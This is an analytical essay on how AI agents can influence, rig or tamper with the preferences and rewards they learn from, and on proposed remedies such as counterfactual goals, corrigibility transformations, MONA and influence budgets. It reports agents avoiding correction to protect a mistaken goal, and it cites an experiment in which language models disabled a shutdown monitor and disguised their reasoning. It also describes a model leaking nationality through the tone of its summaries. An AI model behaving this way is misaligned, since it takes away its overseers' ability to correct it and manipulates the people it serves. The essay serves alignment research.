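P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

For each environment, the formula averages what the original process would have learned from the histories that the default policy would produce. The agent's actual policy does not appear in it.

The method removes the agent's incentive to nudge the overseer. If the default is to leave the overseer alone, the odds of an easy or a hard job stay at 50:50 whatever the agent does, so the agent would lose 1 by nudging and gain nothing.

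A counterfactual goal also handles a case that stability did not, in which a shorter style of report happened to make the easy job more appealing. A counterfactual agent would still write the shorter report, because it takes less effort, but would then do whichever job the overseer would have wanted without the report's influence. The report still changes what the overseer wants, but no longer changes the agent's goal. The overseer may therefore be puzzled to receive a hard job that they have stopped wanting.

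Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward after each action to cancel any expected shift. The corrections can produce strange goals. Suppose one parent always says "banker", the other is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and asking the first parent is the default. If the child asks the second parent and hears "banker", the corrected reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, so the child would gain by doing badly as a doctor.

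### Which causal link to remove

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* studies the same problem with *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with solid arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of solid arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Removing an arrow from every such path therefore removes the reason. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so an agent may have no reason to influence something even if such a path exists.

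*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent can rewire its reward to a value higher than any it could get without rewiring, its best policy is to do so at every opportunity.

The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's first reward function rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two special squares that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything, because its action affects the later reward function, which in turn affects its later rewards.

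| Design | Link removed | Behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and considers later changes | Later reward function → rewards it counts now | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | The same link, and later reward function → its planned actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
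| Learns the intended reward directly | User's feedback → reward | Goes to the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
| Uses the counterfactual reward | Actual reward function → reward | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third agents judge every future outcome by their current reward function, so they gain nothing by changing it to make rocks and diamonds both worth 1. But the second agent takes later changes into account. It foresees that it would stop collecting rocks if the user corrected it, so it protects its mistaken goal by avoiding the user. The third agent plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to resist correction. It also has no reason to prepare for a correction it could have foreseen, or to protect a good reward function from accidents.

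Direct learning treats the intended reward as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Feedback then affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. The counterfactual agent similarly has a reason to learn more about what would have happened under the default. Both agents can prepare for several possible goals while they are still uncertain, which may make them more careful about side effects.

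All these results require the reward function or feedback to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to seem more willing to cooperate.

An agent can also inflate its reward without changing its reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, so its reward function stays correct but receives false information. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest image, since an agent that has faked a picture still knows the diamond isn't there. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately.

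### Who chooses the default

The counterfactual method requires a default policy but doesn't specify which one. In the gridworld experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer determined the agent's goal. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have determined it, and the same agent would have become a doctor when the parents disagreed. A defender of the method can reply that the designer chooses the default once, before the agent exists, so the agent can't influence the choice. The usual advice is to pick a default policy that influences people as little as possible.

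People may need prompting before they form or express a view, so doing nothing may be a poor default, even though it seems like the obvious choice. If nobody had switched the agent on, perhaps nobody would have put anything in the envelope. A default that includes asking questions fixes this, but then the wording of the questions matters.

### How the agent could know

The agent also has to estimate something nobody will observe. In the example where overseers got used to downtime, a default of no downtime would keep the limit at 6.71 hours a month instead of letting it drift to 13.42. But an agent that arrived after the drift would find overseers with a mean tolerance of 16.7 hours and would have to work out that it was once 10.

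Direct learning has a harder version of this problem. The agent needs a formula for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward function. It never observes the true reward, so it can't learn this formula from experience, and the designer has to supply it. A common formula assumes that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe feedback from someone the agent has misled.

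The counterfactual method avoids that formula. If people form their opinions in a stable way that the agent can learn, the agent can apply what it has learned to the hypothetical case. This reply is reasonable when the actual and hypothetical worlds are similar, but weaker when the agent has been running for years and few people remember life without it. Both methods can also require a lot of computation.

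Mistakes are serious because either kind of agent may ignore a correction. A direct learner with a faulty formula might dismiss sound feedback as uninformative, and a counterfactual agent might ignore an instruction that people would not have given under the default.

### Correction while the agent is running

Perhaps the most serious objection to uninfluenceable goals comes from Armstrong and colleagues themselves. They write that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it "will almost certainly be riggable". Anything that affects those people's opinions can then affect the reward. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. But designers usually want to be able to make corrections at run time because they expect to get such things wrong.

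*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes a proposal to keep adjusting an agent's reward function as the agent learns, based on how satisfied its users are. The adjustments are partly meant to correct misalignment. Under the definitions above, such an agent would have a reason to influence how satisfied its users say they are.

One reply combines two of the designs in the table. The agent learns its reward by an uninfluenceable process, but plans as though nobody will change that process. It then has no reason to resist a change, so if the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with a fixed reward function.

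Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a related approach that aims to make an agent accept updates to almost any goal without performing worse. The method has three parts:

1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so any other way of preventing updates is a waste of effort.
2. As soon as it selects an action, it receives the predicted long-term value of that action on the assumption that it refuses updates.
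3. It receives a small bonus for choosing to accept them.

Suppose walking straight to a target is worth 10 if nobody interrupts, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal lowers this to 9. With a bonus of 0.1, walking straight to the target and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, the highest score available. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not it receives one, so it does not try to provoke a shutdown.

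This method also needs a counterfactual estimate, but one that is easier to test. Hudson suggests that during training, an agent's choice to accept updates should take effect only some of the time, so that the agent can also learn what happens when it refuses them. The method does not discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for the agent. And although it removes a motive for influence, an agent could still change its overseer's mind as a side effect of its work.

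Hudson tried a version of this on three language models by describing the goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it saw that they intended to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass, they disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1 percent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to almost none. They still tried to cheat 92 percent of the time. The result suggests that models can follow such a goal when the prompt states it, but Hudson did not train any language model on the transformed reward.

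### Removing the link during training

Some recent proposals limit what training can reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the reward for one step at a time. This alone would make the agent short-sighted, so an overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future. The researchers use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

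In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. A model trained with MONA instead scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

The agent still has a reason to sway the overseer's approval within a single step, for example by making a bad action look promising. The approval must also be based on the overseer's judgement, not on results. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them using only the summary. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because that improved the copy's decisions. Preventing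 the agent's own later actions from affecting the reward did not help, because the summary could still affect it through the copy's decisions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and propose training a system only to predict. It learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its predictions never serve as a training signal. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are among all possible ones. The proposal also depends on a method for separating facts from claims in the data, for which they set requirements but provide no finished algorithm. The guarantee covers only the predictor. If someone builds an agent around it that learns goals from people, that agent could still influence the goals it learns.

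### What a fixed goal leaves open

A goal that the agent cannot influence can still be a bad one. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose reward is the amount that its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this reward function, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property does not guarantee what its name suggests. This is a fair criticism of the name, though Armstrong and colleagues set out to protect what the agent learns, not its teachers.

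An agent that wants to learn its true goal may also go too far in trying to learn it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. A designer would have to prevent that by other means, such as limiting how the agent may ask.

The counterfactual agent also disregards changes of mind that it causes, even ones that people may welcome. Suppose the overseer wanted the hard job until the agent truthfully explained that it would take three years. If the default is silence, the agent pursues what the overseer would have wanted without hearing this, so it would still start the hard job.

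## The case that no formal optimum settles which preferences count

Whether the agent should still start the hard job depends on whether it serves the overseer as they were before or after hearing about the three years. Carroll and colleagues argue that every objective implies an answer to questions like this, even if its designer never thought about them. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

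Suppose the assistant did nothing to change Alice's mind. It still has to obey either the earlier Alice or the later one. Its learning process would then be uninfluenceable whichever one it followed, so requiring that property does not help the designer choose.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each *cognitive state* θ that the person might be in. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges the agent's behaviour, including beliefs and moods. An action can change both the world and the person, so the model specifies the probability

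T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action a turns state s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′.

Any of the reward functions can judge any step. Someone who is sober can have an opinion about how friends should treat them when they are drunk, and the model keeps this separate from the opinion they would have when drunk. Let r_θ(t) be the reward that the person would give to step t if they were in cognitive state θ. Over H steps, a policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximizes

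E[r_θ(0) + r_θ(1) + … + r_θ(H − 1)]

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach. Adding θ to the state does not remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which θ to evaluate each step with.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. Bob's judgement of each step depends on whether he judges it as a conspiracy theorist or in his natural state.

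| | Natural Bob's reward | Influenced Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, natural Bob would give a total of 100 to a system that always does nothing and −1,000 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would give the first system −1,000 and the second 1,000. The two Bobs want opposite policies, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

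One option is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob is still the judge. The next nine steps score 100 each, bringing the total to 800. Doing nothing scores 100 in total, so the system converts him.

Another way is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way and would convert him back if he recovered by chance.

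A defender of real-time reward could argue that if the scores are correct, converting Bob must be right, because 800 is more than 100. This assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 from natural Bob. Perhaps natural Bob should object more strongly when more steps are at stake. But then influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

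Carroll and colleagues also give a case in which real-time reward overrules everyone.

| | Original self's reward | Influenced self's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influence | 0 | 20 |

Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points at every step. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns a real-time reward of 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last one earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced self scores everything higher. The agent sacrifices reward with certainty, as the child did to ask the more convenient parent.

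### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each row below gives a sum whose expected value the agent maximizes, except the last row, which sets a condition.

| Objective | Formula or condition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_θt(t) | The person at each step |
| Final reward | Σ_t r_θH(t) | The person at the end |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_θ0(t) | The person at the start |
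| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × r_θ(t) | The person as they would have been by then without the agent |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_θt(t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of every course of θ as they are under inaction | The person at each step |
| Myopic reward | r_θt(t), for the current step only | The person now |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_θ*(t) | One cognitive state θ*, which the designer chooses |
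| ParetoUD | At least as good as inaction for every θ, and no other such policy is better for one θ without being worse for another | Every self the person could become |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.

Two more examples show how the objectives differ. In the first, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike the life. In the second, a reader enjoys clickbait more than ordinary news in the moment but becomes disillusioned with the recommendations after seeing it. Inaction here means showing ordinary news.

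| Objective | Natural Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him, if there are at least three steps | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step, then stops | Shows news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
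| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to influence people, because only their opinion afterwards counts. The agent would convert Bob even if there were only one step. It keeps Derek writing poetry until just before the end, then stops so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the years he disliked.

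An agent that optimizes the initial reward can still gain by changing the person, if that is the way to score well on that reward. This objective seems safer because the agent cannot gain by changing the reward used to evaluate it, but it turns Derek into someone who would rate his own life −10 at every step. It can also keep people from outgrowing the preferences they started with. If a therapy chatbot's user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

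In a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked*, initial reward and real-time reward give a robot opposite incentives. The robot cooks with a person who comes to like whichever task they do. The person at first cares only about carrying plates, but each soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions can do what they like more often. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep the person away from the onions, even when carrying one would help the team, in case they start to like carrying them.

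Natural-shifts reward avoids some lock-in by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. It doesn't reward helping people improve beyond that, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right θ*, but the original problem was how to pick it.

The constrained objective forbids the agent from changing how θ evolves, which often leaves it with nothing to do. ParetoUD allows influence that every self would welcome. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that remaining undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD lets the agent push Taylor toward either career but does not determine which, so the agent may choose by an arbitrary tie-break.

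In most cases, ParetoUD is far more restrictive. *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. One reason is that it gives a veto to every self the person could become under any policy. A system that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist must satisfy that version of Bob before it can do anything, even if the policy it chooses would never create him.

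Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods already resemble some of these objectives, under idealized assumptions. Training recommender systems on clicks is close to optimizing real-time reward. RLHF is close to optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it and may have been flattered or misled by it. Learning a user's reward function once and then optimizing it over long conversations is close to optimizing initial reward.

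The failure of eight objectives does not prove that every other objective would fail, and Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. But the eight fail even in examples where the designer knows every reward function and exactly how each action changes the person, so better data alone would not remove the difficulty. A real designer would also have to estimate both.

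### How far ahead the agent looks

Influence often has an immediate cost and a later benefit, so shortening the agent's *horizon*, the number of steps whose reward it counts, may seem like a simple remedy. Converting Bob costs 110 at the first step, where the system gets −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 at each later step. It is worthwhile under real-time reward if

90 × (H − 1) > 110

which is true from the third step onwards.

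Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite problems with two reward functions, no randomness, and influence that cannot be undone. If the person's long-run average real-time reward can be higher after influence than without it, every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough, because the repeated gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward. The theorem does not cover Bob, who can return to his natural state, but the arithmetic is similar.

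A short horizon can create other incentives. Suppose the reader gives 5 to clickbait and 3 to news, but after seeing clickbait gives only 1 to anything. An agent that looks one step ahead shows clickbait immediately and earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 over ten steps. An agent that looks ten steps ahead shows news nine times, then clickbait once, and earns 32. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to include the later losses from clickbait might also be long enough to make encouraging addiction worthwhile.

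Lengthening the horizon can make influence optimal and then suboptimal again. In another of the paper's examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system only at 5 and 20 steps would not see it choose influence.

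It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. By 2016, YouTube was choosing each video partly by the expected length of the whole viewing session. Such a system optimizes only one recommendation at a time, but the length of the session also depends on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if its predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining moves it towards the policy a long-horizon agent would choose. Anyone relying on one-step training to prevent influence therefore has to check what the one-step reward measures.

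How far ahead the user looks also matters. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to engage with a recommendation and whose impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm's objective is long engagement. The user is the leader in a Stackelberg game and can teach the algorithm by refusing tempting content, giving up some enjoyment now.

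Suppose calm music is worth 10 to someone at work, and a favourite singer, who is distracting, is worth 8. If other users have taught the algorithm to recommend the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if the user looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, which serves the algorithm's objective. A button that signals disinterest at a small loss of value to the user shortens the horizon required. If the singer holds the user's attention for twice as long as calm music and pressing the button loses the user 0.5, the required horizon falls to 3.25.

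Such a button might help people whose impulses and judgement conflict. It would not settle the dispute between the two Bobs, because Shirali assumes that the user's interests stay fixed during a session and that only the rational side's rewards count. In the terms of the eight objectives, the second assumption is a choice of privileged reward.

### Planning, stability and baselines among the eight

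The eight objectives correspond roughly to the other ways of dealing with an agent's influence. These parallels with operations research come from comparing the definitions, and Carroll and colleagues do not draw them.

Final reward is closest to anticipating optimization, because the agent takes into account how its policy will affect the person's reward function at the end. Under real-time reward, the agent takes these effects into account at every step. Under both objectives, the agent treats Bob's opinions much as the Istanbul planners treat their bridges, as something its decisions can affect.

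Initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward hold the target fixed, in the sense that the agent's policy cannot change who the judge will be. Natural-shifts reward is a version of the counterfactual default policy, with inaction as the default. Derek's case shows that this protects the agent's goal but not the person.

Myopic reward has something in common with stability, because the agent serves the person's current preferences and ignores how its action will affect them later. "Always do nothing" is the best policy for natural Bob, "always show conspiracy theories" is the best policy for influenced Bob, and each policy keeps him as he is. Both are stable points, so the one a myopic system settles on depends on which Bob it starts with.

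Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD both use inaction as a baseline, but the first limits how the person changes, while the second limits how much worse off any of the person's possible selves can be. Most influence that people welcome, such as education, would break the first limit but might satisfy the second.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes something looser than forbidding influence altogether. It compares the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measures the gap between the preferences that each would produce on average at time t:

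Δ(t) = distance between E[θ_t] under π and E[θ_t] under π₀

A policy must then satisfy two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B limits the total influence, and δ_max limits the influence at each step. Within these limits, the agent may do whatever it estimates is best for the person.

In the earlier example of the agent that maintains computers, the overseers' average tolerance rises by half an hour for each hour of downtime they experience. If the baseline is no downtime and δ_max is 2, the agent may use at most 4 hours of downtime a month. A budget of 12 over two years is stricter, because it allows an average gap of only half an hour, and therefore about one hour of downtime a month. A change in preferences counts against the budget in every month that it lasts, so a new taste that people keep uses more of it than one they soon lose.

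δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole gap from the baseline at time t, so an agent could make the full permitted change in a single step. Both limits also compare only averages. If a system pushed half its users towards one political extreme and half towards the other, the average could stay the same, and the measured influence would be zero. The constrained real-time objective would detect this because it compares the whole distribution of preferences.

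Justifying the baseline is harder, and *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice open. It suggests minimal intervention for some settings, and a human tutor as a possible comparison for an AI tutor. It acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but fails when people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, if a gambler would otherwise have gone further into debt, a system that helped them lose interest in gambling would use its influence budget, while one that did nothing would use none of it.

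Even a simple example can require an arbitrary baseline. Carroll and colleagues treat showing the reader ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would probably do that by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline, showing news would count as influencing the reader.

Bounded influence is one of several constraints in *Constructive Alignment*, and some of the others address how a person changes. *Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences not be expected to grow. The agent that truthfully tells its overseer the hard job will take three years would satisfy this, and one that lied would not. But bounded influence would still count the effect of telling the truth against the budget.

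*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. By itself, this has the same weakness as final reward, because the agent could satisfy it by converting Bob. It needs the limit on influence to stop the agent from producing the endorsement, so it also depends on the baseline.

Setting a baseline for a whole population is harder still. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also change through cultural drift, the replacement of generations and sudden changes in circumstances. It studies how the strength of alignment interacts with these changes and with the structure of a society. The baseline would need a forecast of the population's values without AI, and nobody could check that forecast once most people were using AI.

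### When there is no settled preference

All these proposals assume that at any given moment, a person has a definite preference that an agent could measure, serve or change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false of the feedback used in RLHF. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers people give when they have no opinion, construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misread the task.

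In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, someone rated the harm of a request for ways to sabotage a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and the harm of an equivalent request in different words at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to mistakes, and only 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. These figures cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent. About 20 percent of all the pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated in that dataset differed by at least 15 points.

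Averaging over many raters would not cancel the errors Ghafouri and colleagues found, because those errors leaned in one direction. The less consistent raters rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers can carry information, since a person who chooses A three times out of four may have a weak preference for A. It is still unknown whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

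Preferences about serious matters can be unstable too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in several sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others changed their answers in no clear pattern. No AI system was trying to persuade the participants, so the study gives some idea of how much answers can vary without that influence.

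This evidence supports Carroll and colleagues' view that a single fixed reward function is unrealistic, but it creates a problem for their model. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person at that moment. By this definition, the rater who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 had three reward functions, and an agent would have to decide which to serve. A more sensible conclusion is that the rater did not care. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that reflect new judgement and ignore those that reflect tiredness or inattention, and that choices alone do not reveal which kind of change has occurred.

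Asking is also harder to distinguish from influencing when preferences are unsettled. Drilling a test well reveals how much oil is already there, but if a person has no view until someone asks, the question helps create the answer, and even an honest question is partly a Type 1 decision. An agent could then influence the answer by choosing among several fair wordings, without misleading anyone. A limit on how far the agent may move people's preferences would have no definite baseline, because there would be no original preference to compare with the answer.

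### What an imperfect baseline can rule out

Defenders of fixed targets can accept most of this and still want a baseline. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that comparing an agent with inaction is useful even though inaction is hard to define, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. They also point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

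Bob's case supports this reply. The baseline could be no system at all, a system that shows the most popular articles, or one that picks articles at random. Bob would probably not become a committed conspiracy theorist under any of these, so a designer can forbid the system from converting him without choosing among them. The choice matters more for milder influence, such as a recommender that gradually interests someone in jazz.

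A designer could build this into the rule by using several baselines and forbidding only influence that exceeds the limit under every one of them. An AI tutor that had roughly the effect of a human one would pass, and the system that converts Bob would fail. A stricter rule, requiring the agent to stay within the limit under all the baselines, would often be impossible to satisfy. If a pupil's interests after a year with no tutor and after a year with a human tutor would be 5 units apart, no policy can stay within 2 units of both. The weaker rule would let through some influence that people object to, and somebody would still have to choose the baselines.

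It would also do little about past influence. The assistant that gave brief answers until most of its users preferred them is now normal to them. If the developer takes the present assistant as the only baseline, continuing to give brief answers counts as no influence, and returning to the detailed answers that most users originally wanted would use up the budget.

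## Can mathematics separate learning from influence?

The choice of baseline would matter less if a formal test could distinguish between an agent that learns what people want and one that changes what they want. A designer could build the test into the agent's training without first deciding which of a person's preferences count.

Operations research already seems to have a test that could separate learning from influence. Uncertainty is Type 1 if a decision changes the probabilities, and Type 2 if the decision only affects when an unknown is revealed. Bazotte, Carvalho and Vidal (2024), in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Solving Two-Stage Stochastic Programs*, mention another name for Type 2, "exogenous uncertainty with endogenous observability", which describes an honest question well. If questions are Type 2 and nudges are Type 1, the designer only has to check the type to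 tell them apart.

### One dam, two descriptions

The type depends on how somebody writes the model. Take the dam whose engineer could treat either the flood or the dam's failure as the random event. Suppose the year's highest flood is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres, a dam of height x fails if the flood is higher than x, and a failure costs 100. With the flood as the random parameter, the height of the dam appears in the loss:

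loss = 100 if flood > x, otherwise 0, where the flood is uniform from 0 to 10

With the failure as the random parameter, the height appears in the probability:

loss = 100 if the dam fails, otherwise 0, where P(failure) = 1 − x/10

An 8-metre dam has an expected loss of 20 under both descriptions. The river and the dam are the same in each, but the uncertainty is exogenous in one and Type 1 in the other.

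A model can also represent learning as influence. Abtahi and colleagues study a company that pays for market research, which does not change its customers. But their model treats the research as a decision that controls the variance of demand, so in the model it changes a probability distribution. A test that looked for decision-dependent probabilities would flag the market research and could miss a decision that actually prevents a disaster.

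### Moving the influence into the objective

Modellers can often rewrite an endogenous problem as an exogenous one. One way is to move the decision out of the distribution and into the function being optimized. Reuven Rubinstein and Alexander Shapiro called this the *push-in* technique in 1993.

It works on the overseer who may want an easy job, worth 10 to the agent, or a hard one, worth 1. Spending 1 on a nudge raises the probability of "easy" from 0.5 to 0.9. Now draw a number ω uniformly from 0 to 1, and let the overseer want the easy job if

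ω < 0.5 when the agent does nothing

ω < 0.9 when the agent spends

| ω | Share of cases | Payoff from doing nothing | Payoff from spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% | 10 (easy) | 9 (easy) |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40% | 1 (hard) | 9 (easy) |
| Above 0.9 | 10% | 1 (hard) | 0 (hard) |

The averages are still 5.5 and 8.1. The agent can't affect ω, so the uncertainty is now exogenous. But in the 40 percent of cases where ω is between 0.5 and 0.9, the agent's decision determines which job the overseer wants. The agent's influence is now part of the objective instead of the distribution, and the agent has the same reason to spend as before.

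A change of measure, which Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues describe as a way to turn some endogenous problems into ordinary ones, hides the influence even better. It keeps the original 50:50 odds and reweights the payoffs. Spending multiplies the weight of the easy payoff by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and that of the hard payoff by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2:

0.5 × 1.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 8.1

In this version, the overseer's wishes never seem to change. The agent just appears to care more about one of them after spending.

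Researchers use these methods because they make problems easier to solve. Bazotte and colleagues combine each decision with random numbers that do not depend on it, then optimize over a large sample of those numbers. They tested this on designing a network and protecting its facilities. The original problem was non-convex for most of the distributions they tried, but the rewritten one was always a mixed-integer linear program, a form that standard solvers handle well. On average, the method took less than an hour to find plans estimated to be within 1 percent of the optimum. It requires the planner to know how each decision affects the distribution.

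The published version, *Solving Two-Stage Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty via Random Variable Transformation*, describes the original and rewritten programs as equivalent. A planner can therefore solve the easier, rewritten program and get the same answer. The equivalence also means that showing an agent's uncertainty to be exogenous is no evidence that the agent avoids manipulating people.

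### Whose mind the nudge changes

The rewritten problem suggests a better test, which is to hold ω fixed, change the action, and see whether the parameter changes. Drilling a test well leaves the amount of oil the same for every ω, whereas the nudge changes the overseer's wish for 40 percent of the values of ω. Requiring the parameter to stay the same is close to the condition Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, with ω in place of the environment.

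The probabilities do not determine how the overseer's preference depends on ω. Suppose that after a nudge, the overseer wants the easy job when ω is above 0.1, rather than when it is below 0.9. The probability of "easy" is still 0.9 and the agent's expected payoffs are the same, but the nudge now affects different people, and a few of them react against it.

| Effect of the nudge on the overseer | Easy if ω < 0.9 | Easy if ω > 0.1 |
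|---|---|---|
| Wants the easy job either way | 50% | 40% |
| Switches from hard to easy | 40% | 50% |
| Switches from easy to hard | 0% | 10% |
| Wants the hard job either way | 10% | 0% |

Which column is right makes no difference to an agent that maximizes its expected learned reward, but it matters to an agent that pursues what the overseer would have wanted without the nudge. Suppose someone has nudged the overseer, who now asks for the easy job. The probability that the overseer would have wanted the easy job anyway is 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent, in the left column and 0.4/0.9, or 44 percent, in the right column. So if the right column is correct, the overseer would more likely have wanted the hard job.

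An experiment that nudged a random half of thousands of overseers would estimate the 0.5 and the 0.9 very accurately. It still would not distinguish the columns, because nobody can both nudge and not nudge the same person at the same moment. A researcher needs a causal assumption to choose between the columns, for instance that the nudge never puts anyone off the easy job.

### A chess player that wants to lose

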